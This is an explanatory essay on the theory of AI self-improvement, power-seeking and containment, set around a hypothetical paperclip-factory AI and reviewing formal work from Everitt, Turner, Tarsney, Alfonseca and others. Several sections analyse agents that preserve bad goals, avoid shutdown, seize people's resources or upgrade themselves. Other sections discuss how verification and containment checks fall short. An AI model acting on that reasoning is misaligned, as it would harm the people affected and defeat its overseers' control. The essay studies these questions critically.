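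Amin's example is a programming language that can alter its own rules. In this language, an expression in brackets applies its first item to the rest, so (+ 1 2) gives 3. Normally (2 3 4) makes no sense because 2 isn't an operation. One proposed change would multiply all the items together when the first is a number, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The gate accepted this change because it came with a proof, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that it adds new behaviour without altering existing behaviour. Another proposal would have doubled every numerical result, which would change what (+ 1 2) means. The gate refused it because no valid proof was possible. The system can also change the gate's rules, but only through another gate one level up.

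This works because the gate checks a narrow property, that existing expressions keep their values. This property has an exact definition, and a proof can establish it without predicting which new programs people will write. The factory's AI could use the same method to show that a new planner never spends more than the budget. Defining "serves the goal of making paperclips" exactly would be much harder, and a planner could keep every old rule while doing new and harmful things that no rule covers. The trusted kernel, the small program that checks the proofs, also remains outside the process, so the system never has to prove that its most basic reasoning is sound. Amin lists the theory of repeated self-reference among the open questions.

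*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines the limits of systems that accept a modification only after verifying it. No such check can recognize every improvement, though one can still be valuable for many changes. The proofs use programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions, much as Löb's proof uses a sentence about its own provability.

### Which goal should judge the change?

All of these methods assume that the AI judges its successor by its present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt and colleagues asked what happens if it doesn't. They compared three ways in which an agent might value its future:

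- A hedonistic agent scores future events by whatever goal it will have at the time.
- An ignorant agent uses its present goal but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A realistic agent uses its present goal and takes into account how the changes will affect its later behaviour.

Suppose the factory's AI can keep its goal and make 1,000 clips, or adopt a new goal that awards a score of one million whatever happens. With the new goal, it would stop making clips. The three agents value these options differently:

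| Agent | Keep the goal | Adopt the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Ignorant | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Realistic | 1,000 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference, so it might make the change by accident or in return for one extra clip. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that a perfectly rational agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and evaluates them with its current utility function.

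The result proves that, under certain conditions, an AI would protect its goals, as Omohundro expected. It also shows that intelligence alone doesn't lead an agent to preserve its goals, because the hedonistic agent may plan as well as the realistic one. "Harmless" means harmless by the agent's current goal, so a realistic agent with a bad goal will preserve it.

The theorem doesn't solve the problem of trust, because its perfectly rational agent can work out how any modified version of itself would behave. Vinge's principle rules this out when the successor is smarter. Everitt and colleagues identified the question an AI should ask about its successor, and researchers working on tiling try to answer it without knowing the successor's actions. Some writers later argued that an AI that couldn't answer this question would decline to improve itself.

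### Does any of this apply to systems that learn?

Language models don't choose their actions by searching for proofs, and their developers don't have to wait for a theorem. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system, drops Schmidhuber's requirement of proof and tests each rewrite instead. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a formal model of similar systems, in which a language model stays fixed while the software around it changes. The system generates candidate changes to that software, and its performance on tasks determines their value. Löb's theorem doesn't obstruct this procedure, because the procedure relies on test scores rather than proofs.

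An AI that relies on tests to judge a successor has to assume that the results carry over to situations nobody tested. Suppose a proposed successor passes all 3,000 of its tests. If the tests are a fair sample of its future work, standard statistics give 95% confidence that its failure rate is below one in 1,000 decisions. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in its next 1,000 decisions. The tests may also not be a fair sample, because a smarter successor's own plans will probably lead it into new situations, and it may recognize a test and behave differently.

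If an AI rewrites itself 100 times, and each rewrite has a 1% chance of corrupting its goal, the goal has only a 37% chance of surviving. This is the best argument for seeking proof that each rewrite preserves the goal, because proof can in principle make the chance of error at each step very small. But a proof applies to a mathematical description of the system, and mistakes in the description also accumulate.

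Tests can also reward the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* includes a result in which a system never modifies its goals, but its true performance falls because the measure used to judge it differs from the real objective. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses another conflict, which Wang and colleagues identified in 2025, in which changes that raise a system's utility can weaken its ability to learn. If a system's capacity to represent things can grow without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer teach it how to behave in new cases. A rewrite could then improve the system's immediate output while making its later mistakes harder to correct.

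The objection is right that Löb's theorem, in its strict form, constrains agents that demand proof and has little direct bearing on a language model that proposes and tests new code. But whether the factory's AI relies on proofs, probabilities or test results, to trust its successor it still has to judge all of the successor's actions in the abstract, from limited knowledge of its design and record. A learned system can install the successor without making that judgement, so the lack of a good way to make it won't necessarily stop the system.

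## Mathematical tests of the claim that most goals favour self-improvement, from 2015

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that agents with very different final goals would want to be smarter. From 2015 on, several researchers tried to turn such arguments into theorems, and others checked how much the theorems prove. Most of the results concern resources and options, and the agents in them already choose perfectly. An older result about information comes closer to explaining why an agent might want a better mind.

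### What information and thinking are worth

In 1967, Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal decision-maker. Let *x* be what the agent might learn and *a* an action. The left side of the formula is the best the agent can expect if it has to choose without knowing *x*, and the right side is the best it can expect if it learns *x* first:

max over a of [ Σ P(x) × EU(a | x) ] ≤ Σ P(x) × [ max over a of EU(a | x) ]

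The proof is that whatever the agent learns, it can still take the action it would have taken without the information, so it can't expect to do worse. The difference between the two sides is the value of the information, which was 450 boxes when the factory's AI could test the experimental machine.

The theorem also assumes that nobody else responds to what the agent will know. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow describes an AI that wants only paperclips but would give some up to avoid free information. A predictor who never makes mistakes studied the AI's program and gave it 100 clips yesterday if the prediction was that it would hand over one clip tomorrow. If the AI finds out beforehand whether it has the 100 clips, it will refuse to hand one over, because refusing saves a clip either way. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the AI gets nothing. If it stays ignorant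 and treats its own choice as evidence of the prediction, it will hand over the clip and keep 99. It would therefore be willing to give up 90 clips to stay ignorant, since it would still have 9 left. An AI that could commit itself to a plan in advance would keep all 99.

Thinking can be valuable in a similar way to information, except that the answer to a calculation already follows from what the agent knows. The value of a computation is

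expected utility of the choice after thinking − expected utility of the choice now − cost of thinking

Suppose the factory's AI has a production schedule that will make 1,000 clips, and a new one whose output it hasn't calculated. In its experience, half of such schedules make 1,300 clips and half make 600. The average is 950, so if it chooses without calculating, it keeps the old schedule. If it calculates the new schedule's output first, it will make 1,300 clips half the time and otherwise fall back on 1,000. That averages 1,150, a gain of 150. If the calculation uses machine time worth 40 clips, the net gain is 110 clips. If it uses 200 clips' worth, the result is a net loss of 50, and the AI should start work on the old schedule without doing the calculation.

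A faster processor could change that decision. If the AI gives up only 100 clips to do the calculation, instead of 200, it comes out 50 clips ahead. It would gain 5,000 clips over 100 similar decisions, so it should get the processor if doing so takes fewer than that. This is a direct mathematical reason for an agent to improve its own thinking, and the same reasoning would apply if its goal were to make staples.

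Good's guarantee doesn't hold for an imperfect thinker. If the calculation has a fault that makes every new schedule look good, the AI will always switch and will average 950 clips. It would average 50 more if it never considered switching, even if the calculation used no time or resources.

### Regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked whether a powerful agent would leave alone a part of the world that it cares nothing about. Their model works as follows:

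1. The universe consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state.
2. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. More resources make more actions possible, and some actions produce new resources.
3. The final state of each region has some utility, and the agent's total is the sum over all regions.
4. The agent follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total.

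Suppose every state of one region has the same utility for the agent. If the agent can extract resources there, recover what it spent doing so, and use the gain to do better elsewhere than it could without those resources, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region, because leaving it alone would reduce the agent's utility elsewhere with no benefit in return.

The result still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as it gains more by using the region's resources elsewhere than it could lose from any change to the region. For example, if the factory's AI values the meadow next door at no more than 50 clips, and the ore beneath it would yield another 80, every optimal strategy includes digging up the ore.

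Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated this with a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent cares about a row of four 0s and uses only that row, it can burn two bits and flip the other two, ending with two 1s. If it instead burns four bits in a neighbouring row that it doesn't care about, it can flip all four 0s.

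The theorem does not establish how often its conditions hold in the real world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought they would probably hold for people's surroundings, because each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day and the plants and animals on it hold about ten times as much chemical energy. They concluded that an agent indifferent to people would trade with them only as long as trade brought it more resources than taking theirs by force. This conclusion depends on the theorem's assumption that the agent is strong enough to take people's resources while using few of its own.

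The model covers self-improvement only crudely. One could let the agent act once every hundred turns, and more often after it acquires certain resources, as a stand-in for computing power. The agent would then act more often but wouldn't choose any better, because it already follows the best feasible strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares called such solutions "somewhat ad hoc". They suggested that a model of limited agents might reveal incentives to acquire computing power, learn truths that are hard to compute and become more rational, but left that model to future work.

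### Counting reward functions

The phrase "most goals" needs a definition, since there are infinitely many possible goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it for agents that move among a finite number of states. A goal is represented by a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

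Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to the end state A, where it stays forever. Right leads to a choice between two other end states, B and C. Only the end states carry rewards, which are 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign them:

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
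| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is optimal in four of the six cases, and any three different rewards would give the same count. With one end state on the left and 99 on the right, going right would be optimal in 99% of the arrangements.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the options on the right contain a copy of those on the left, with the same pattern but different states. Suppose also that the agent has no other way to reach either set. Then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour right as favour left. By a related theorem, agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to end up in the larger set of final situations. If switching an agent off puts it in a single state that it can never leave, most reward functions favour staying on. In the video game Pac-Man,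 for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, though few resemble the game's own score.

They defined the power of a state *s* as the average, over possible reward functions *R*, of how much reward the agent could go on to collect from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

*V*(*s*) is the total reward an agent gets if it starts at *s* and follows an optimal policy, and γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and rescales the rest. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2, and the point where the agent chooses between B and C has a power of 2/3.

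An action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for more goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and is optimal with a probability of 1/3, while another leads to a power of 2/3 but is optimal with a probability of 2/3.

The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. If A were four slightly different states that the agent could choose between, left would be optimal in two-thirds of the arrangements. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) used this to pose a dilemma in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad replaces the switched-off state with Dreamland, a vast network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the theorem, most reward functions now favour Dreamland. If real agents would go there, their makers have an easy way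 to neutralize them. But if the agents would see that its states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what they will do, including whether they will avoid being switched off.

### Why an optimal agent has no use for better thinking

Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to cognitive enhancement, because it assumes an agent with an optimal policy, which already knows which end state is best. If the tree had a third branch, in which the agent improved its planning and then returned to the same choice, the agent would reach the same end state, only later. No reward function would favour this detour unless the detour had a reward of its own. A robot arm or a bank account is different because it could let the agent reach a new end state, and the theorem's result depends on how many end states the agent can reach.

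Now suppose an agent can examine only *k* of the end states, chosen at random, before it goes to the best one it has found. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, it can expect a reward of

k / (k + 1)

An agent that examines one state expects a reward of 0.5, and one that examines three expects 0.75. Examining a tenth state adds only about 0.009. Before subtracting the cost of the upgrade, being able to examine more states never lowers the expected reward for any reward function, so this model doesn't require counting goals. Whether to upgrade depends on how much the agent would gain and what the upgrade costs, and an agent that already plans well may gain very little.

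Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relaxed the assumption that agents act optimally. According to Clark's summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), agents with a much wider range of decision rules tend to move towards states with more options, provided that changing a parameter can redirect them from one goal to another. This result still concerns which states agents move to and doesn't show that they would want to plan better. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) studies agents with limited rationality that can change themselves, the kind of agent a theorem about self-improvement would need to cover.

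*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) states informally that, for almost any final goal, a somewhat irrational AI would make more progress by becoming rational, provided others didn't treat it less favourably as a result. That condition could matter if, for example, a wire supplier offered a simple ordering program a fair price but bargained harder with a system that could outwit it.

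### Randomly drawn desires

Even if being smarter would help an agent, trying to become smarter may not be rational. Gallow observed that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would keep you waiting if it stopped to make itself smarter. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

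Gallow tested whether pursuing self-improvement would be rational by imagining a superintelligence called Sia with randomly drawn desires. The draw favours no outcome over another, and how much Sia wants one outcome is independent of how much she wants the others. In a single decision between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more actions, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance if the strengths of her desires follow a bell curve.

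A gamble is less often Sia's best or worst option than a choice with a known outcome, because it averages her desires for several outcomes, and averages vary less than single desires. Suppose she can order wire, sell the factory or rewrite herself. Ordering and selling each lead to a known outcome, while rewriting leads to one of two others with equal probability. Rewriting then has about a 30% chance of being her best choice, compared with 35% for each of the other two.

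Gallow thought that cognitive enhancement, if anything, leaves more to chance, since Sia wouldn't know which choices she would make afterwards. This is Vinge's principle used as a reason not to improve. But Sia can expect her later choices to be good without knowing what they will be, just as Yudkowsky could expect Kasparov to win. In Gallow's calculation, the probability of each outcome is independent of what Sia wants, so the improved Sia chooses like RandomBlue. If she instead keeps her desires and can choose the better of the two outcomes that follow a rewrite, the chance that rewriting is her best option rises from 30% to 50%, because her favourite is equally likely to be any of the four outcomes, and two of them follow a rewrite.

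Gallow's analysis of decisions with several stages does include later choices. He finds that Sia is biased towards actions that give her more choices later and towards keeping her present desires, but not towards cognitive enhancement, survival or acquiring resources. In an online discussion, Gallow explained that leaving more choices for later has two opposing effects. More of Sia's possible plans begin with such an action, which favours it, but its results are less predictable, which counts against it. He had "no idea" which effect would be stronger in a particular decision. Sia is also ideally rational from the start, so, like Turner's agents, she can't gain from reasoning better.

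### Cognitive enhancement as a kind of power

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reached a conclusion more favourable to the claim by starting from what an agent can bring about. Every plan gives each possible outcome some probability, and Tarsney called this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney assumed that the agent's utility function is random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no function excluded except those that make the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

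If one option offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Money or computing power might widen the range in this way, since either can help with almost any goal.

Tarsney counts cognitive enhancement as power because it lets an agent extract more information from the evidence it already has. An agent that knows more can still act as it would have before, so it loses none of its lotteries. Good's proof uses the same step. Tarsney thus treats the result of thinking like a new observation, which gives better thinking a value that it lacks in Turner and colleagues' model.

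The argument requires the improvement to have no drawbacks. It also requires the agent's conclusions after thinking to match, on average, its estimates beforehand, a condition the AI with the faulty schedule checker doesn't meet. Tarsney acknowledged the idealization and noted that real options nearly always involve trade-offs, so one option rarely includes everything another offers.

When options do involve trade-offs, there may be no answer that suits most goals. Tarsney proved that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. With a utility of 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, the expected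 utilities are:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three good outcomes, one bad | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one good outcome, three bad | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. The factory's AI might face a similar choice between an upgrade that prevents disastrous plans and one that helps it find a brilliant plan more often. Nobody can say which it would choose without knowing the shape of its utility function.

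Tarsney concluded that convergence is more useful for predicting agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Few goals would lead such an agent to turn down that power unless getting it meant giving up a great deal or the alternative was already excellent. When many agents compete, seeking power is risky and closes off other options, so convergence may predict relatively little. This conclusion agrees with Bostrom's view that the first superintelligence is a special case, but it gives the factory's owner little help in predicting whether an ordinary AI would spend its budget on upgrades.

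### Goals that come from training

Thorstad objected to Turner and colleagues' argument on the grounds that real AI systems don't get their goals from a random draw. An agent maximizes the rewards it actually has, so counting the rearrangements of those rewards that favour some action does little to predict what the agent will do. Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that one should expect power-seeking from an arbitrary reward function under their conditions, but that designers usually try to specify a good one. They added that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

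Defenders of convergence can also use this fact against Gallow. Developers train systems to accomplish things, and such goals have a structure that independent random desires lack. An AI that values 1,000 clips highly will probably value 1,001 at least as highly. In the hundred-day factory, doubling the production rate helped with any goal of making as many of something as possible, whether clips, staples or digits of π. Many of the goals that training produces will favour self-improvement if they are mostly like this, but few will if they are mostly like fetching the milk at once. Gallow answered objections to his random draw by asking critics which distribution of desires they would use instead. Only evidence about the goals that training produces could answer that question.

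In 2023, as Clark reports, Krakovna and Kramar considered only the goals compatible with an agent's training. They argued formally that an agent that learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They had to assume that the agent learns such a goal, and their conclusion concerns shutdown, not self-improvement.

Instead of drawing a goal at random, Clark takes an agent's goal as given and asks what would make the agent less likely to achieve it. He asks this about people's power to override an AI, but the same question applies to the limits of an AI's own thinking. If those limits lead the factory's AI to choose worse schedules, it has some reason to remove them, however rare its goal is among all possible goals. Clark concedes that an argument like his gives the direction of an incentive but not its size, and so doesn't predict what the agent will do. The value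 of computation measures the size of the incentive.

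## Proofs that a superintelligence cannot be predicted or contained, from 2016

Before switching on an improved AI, the owner of the paperclip factory would benefit from a guarantee that it won't hurt anyone. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) offered a proof that no general test can give such a guarantee, and concluded that people can't contain a superintelligence even in principle. The journal version (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) kept the title but claimed only that "total containment" is impossible. The proof is correct, but it rules out a test that works on every possible program, and the owner needs to test only one.

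### The halting problem

The proof relies on Turing's 1936 proof that no checker can take any program and any input and always answer correctly whether the program will halt, meaning finish. A program that counts to ten halts, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever. Just running the program isn't enough to tell, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

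Turing showed that no such checker can exist. Suppose somebody has written one:

1. Use it to write a new program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program as its input.
2. Contrary asks the checker whether that program would halt if it received its own code as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, Contrary halts.
3. Give Contrary its own code. If the checker answers that Contrary will halt, it runs forever. If the checker answers that it will run forever, it halts.

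The checker is wrong either way. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that predicts whether each author will write a sequel. The catalogue will be wrong about any author who looks up the prediction and does the opposite. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no program can answer every case correctly in a finite time.

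### A program that does harm only if another program halts

Alfonseca and colleagues defined the harming problem as deciding, for any program *R* and any input *D*, whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans. A program that solved it, Harm(*R*, *D*), would always answer true or false. A second program could then block whatever is harmful and allow everything else, which is what they meant by containment. They assumed for the sake of argument that an exact definition of harm already existed.

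To show that Harm can't exist, they described a program called HaltHarm. It takes another program *T* and an input *I*, and does two things:

1. It runs *T* on *I*.
2. If *T* finishes, it does something that harms humans.

In the factory, the harmful act might be to open a valve that releases poisonous gas. Running *T* harms nobody, because *T* has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when *T* halts:

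Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true ⇔ T halts on I

Anyone who had Harm could use it to find out whether any given program halts on a given input. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so no program can solve the harming problem either.

### Rice's theorem

The argument also applies to properties other than harm. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the simple example that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it adds 1 to whatever number it receives. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the commercial example of whether an AI agent stays within its refund limit. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length,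 which anyone can measure.

The proof works like the one about harm. One can write a program that first runs *T* and then, if *T* finishes, behaves in the way in question. A test for that behavior would therefore decide whether *T* halts. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act and observe many times by treating the whole history of an interaction as the output of one computation.

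Alfonseca and colleagues also concluded from Rice's theorem that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is a non-trivial property. However, "plays chess" is also a non-trivial property, and people have no trouble recognizing a chess program when they play against it.

### Why the owner might still check one AI

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks of the journal publication. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) distinguishes predicting arbitrary programs from predicting particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Likewise, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write code to be easier to verify, and they have proved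 that a complete operating system meets its specification.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty using busy beavers, which are tiny Turing machines that do as much as possible before halting. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. They reported about 40 machines with five internal states that nobody had proved would run forever. Although no general method exists for deciding whether a Turing machine halts, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have since decided this for each of 181,385,789 five-state machines and verified the result with proof-checking software. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps.

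Alfonseca and colleagues also wrote that a harm-checker would have to simulate the program. But they cite a six-state machine that halts only after more than 10^36,534 steps. Nobody could run that many steps one at a time, so researchers must have reasoned about the machine's behaviour to work out that it halts.

Alfonseca and colleagues extended their argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. They quoted Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". CSER replied that being able to run any program is different from running programs at random. People could also work through any program on paper, but they choose what to work on for reasons. Designers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The factory's AI, for example, might choose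 only among scheduling routines that its designers have already verified.

Turing's remark about the man with a pencil also shows that the theorem gives no reason to think a smarter AI is harder to check than a less intelligent one. A short program could look for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and empty the factory's bank account if it finds one. Mathematicians have never found such a number or proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether this unintelligent program is dangerous. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca thinks AIs only as intelligent as people would also be impossible to control fully, and asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances.

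The definition of containment is also strict, because it requires a control program to block every harmful program *and* allow every harmless one. A more cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless. If its proofs are right, it never approves a harmful program, though it must reject some harmless ones. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that approximate checks could make the error rate as small as anyone likes, but not zero. The cautious checker's only errors are unnecessary rejections, which are inconvenient for the factory's owner but not dangerous. The checker would be of little use, however, if it rejected every AI capable enough to be worth having.

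The owner can also enforce a limit without predicting whether the AI would break it. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it would overspend, but a bank can refuse any payment above $1,000. This works for harms that have to pass through a single point like the bank, but not for harms that nobody thought to block.

### Finite machines and trained networks

A real computer has limited memory, so the halting problem is decidable for it in principle. A computer with *M* bits of memory has 2^*M* possible states. If it receives no outside input, it must halt or repeat a state within 2^*M* steps, and once it repeats a state it will loop forever.

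This is often impractical. A computer that could examine a billion billion states a second would take two weeks to check all 2^80 states of a machine with 80 bits of memory. For a machine with one million bits, which is tiny by modern standards, the number of states has 301,030 digits. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions. The best move in each is decidable, but a computer examining a billion billion positions a second would need about three billion billion years to visit them all.

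Engineers avoid such searches by dividing a program into simple parts and proving something about each. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that this has worked for restricted programs such as train schedulers, but argued that it can't work for a superintelligence, which would take in the state of the whole world to deal with epidemics or climate change. Their theorem doesn't support this claim, which is about engineering. Still, the difficulty is serious for AI as people now build it, because training produces a neural network with billions of numerical settings, and nobody writes a separate part that keeps the AI from harming people.

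Melo and colleagues point out that a single pass through an ordinary neural network always halts, so one could test every possible input. But a message of only 100 characters, at eight bits each, has 2^800 possible values, a number with 241 digits. Grouping inputs that the network treats alike would make the task more tractable, but Melo and colleagues left applying their approach to language models for future work. CSER also conceded that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and called this a great potential source of risk.

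### Yampolskiy's argument from superior intelligence

Superior intelligence does matter in a proof by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argued as follows:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. The person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
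4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

This argument is Vinge's principle without the restrictions that make it true. The step from 2 to 3 is weak because it equates predicting an agent's decisions with matching its intelligence. A person might correctly predict that the factory's AI will order wire whenever less than a day's supply is left, and still be unable to plan anything else the AI does. Step 3 follows only if the person can predict *every* decision, without a machine's help and about as quickly as the AI makes it. Like the argument about Deep Blue, the proof therefore shows only that people will fail to predict some decisions.

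Yampolskiy acknowledged part of this. He defined unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and wrote that people could still do better than random guessing. He also quoted writers who thought much would remain predictable. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to colonize space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics to rule out some possible futures.

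He nevertheless concluded that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That doesn't follow, because a guarantee of safety needn't involve predicting the AI's actions. An owner who can't predict what the AI will buy next can still know that the bank will refuse any payment above $1,000. Perfect safety may be impossible for other reasons, such as hardware faults, but they aren't part of this proof.

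Yampolskiy also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. RandomBlue is a counterexample, since a weak player finds its next move just as hard to predict as Deep Blue's. He went further than Omohundro or Bostrom in claiming that all instrumental goals reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible, but such a drive would not help an AI that has to fetch a quart of milk immediately.

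### Finding a plan and checking one

An owner who can't predict which plan an AI will propose may still be able to check the plan afterward, though how much this helps depends on the problem. Suppose the owner asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. The owner could find them by dividing 8,051 by each prime number in turn, and would succeed at the 23rd, which is 83. If the AI answers "83 and 97", one multiplication confirms it. If the number instead has 600 digits and is the product of two 300-digit primes, a laptop can still do the multiplication almost instantly, but nobody knows how to find the factors with ordinary computers in a human lifetime. The owner doesn't need to trust the AI or understand how it found the factors, because wrong factors would give the wrong product.

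Now suppose the AI proposes a policy for running the factory for the next 30 years that specifies a response to whatever might happen. If each year could bring any of ten developments, there are 10^30 possible histories. A computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need more than 30,000 years. It would also need correct forecasts of how customers, suppliers and governments would react in each one, and an exact definition of a good result. Waiting to see how the policy turns out would take 30 years and test only one history.

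The owner could approve one year at a time instead, which makes each decision easier to check and reverse. But a good plan that loses money for ten years before making a profit may look the same in its first year as a bad plan that never pays off. An owner who refused both would lose some of the benefit of an AI that can plan further ahead than they can.

As in Amin's system, the AI could supply a proof that its plan has some narrow property, such as never exceeding the budget. The proof could be short even if the policy covers 10^30 histories. Gumbau Mezquita notes that this also prevents the AI from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker. Later experiments measured how well weaker judges can evaluate answers without a proof.

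### Undecidability and alignment in 2025 and 2026

More recent work applies undecidability to alignment and self-improvement, but a proof that no algorithm can decide a question for arbitrary programs still doesn't rule out deciding it for particular ones. Melo and colleagues used Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They concluded that designers should build AIs from parts with proven properties instead of trying to verify a finished one. They see this as support for Omohundro and Tegmark, who argued for this approach in 2023.

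Their simplest design takes an AI that always halts and adds a filter, a second program that judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The filter guarantees that every output passes the judge, so the hard part is writing a judge that recognizes harm. Approving each output separately may also not be enough. When a language model works as an agent, a program runs it repeatedly, and this loop may never end. A fixed limit on the number of steps restores the guarantee of halting.

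Melo and colleagues also proposed making the AI's utility fall over time, so that eventually nothing it could achieve would be worth continuing for. This is weaker than a fixed limit, because it gives the AI a reason to stop but doesn't force it to. They acknowledge that neither method makes the AI safe, since it can do harm before it halts.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that finite machines don't provide a general guarantee. The objection rests on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any Turing machine, one can write a logical statement that is true of some finite structure exactly when the machine halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds on finite machines of every size. That matters if an AI can keep moving to larger computers. If the factory has room for only 100 servers, the number of possible configurations is finite, and the difficulty is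 again how long the search takes.

A further theorem concerns self-improvement. Suppose a rule turns each program into its next version. The program's safety is unchanged if both versions are safe or both are unsafe. If the rule's effect depends only on what a program does, then whether safety is unchanged is a property of the program's behaviour. By Rice's theorem, this property is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it.

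Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it also covers programs whose present safety is unknown. In Gumbau Mezquita's example, a safe program is one that answers every input, and the update deletes all its answers except one, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe also knows that the next won't be.

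For other updates, the question is undecidable. Suppose a program is "safe" if it responds to a stop button, and the update makes it finish one of its other calculations before it responds to anything. Even if the current version responds perfectly, the updated version will respond only if that calculation halts.

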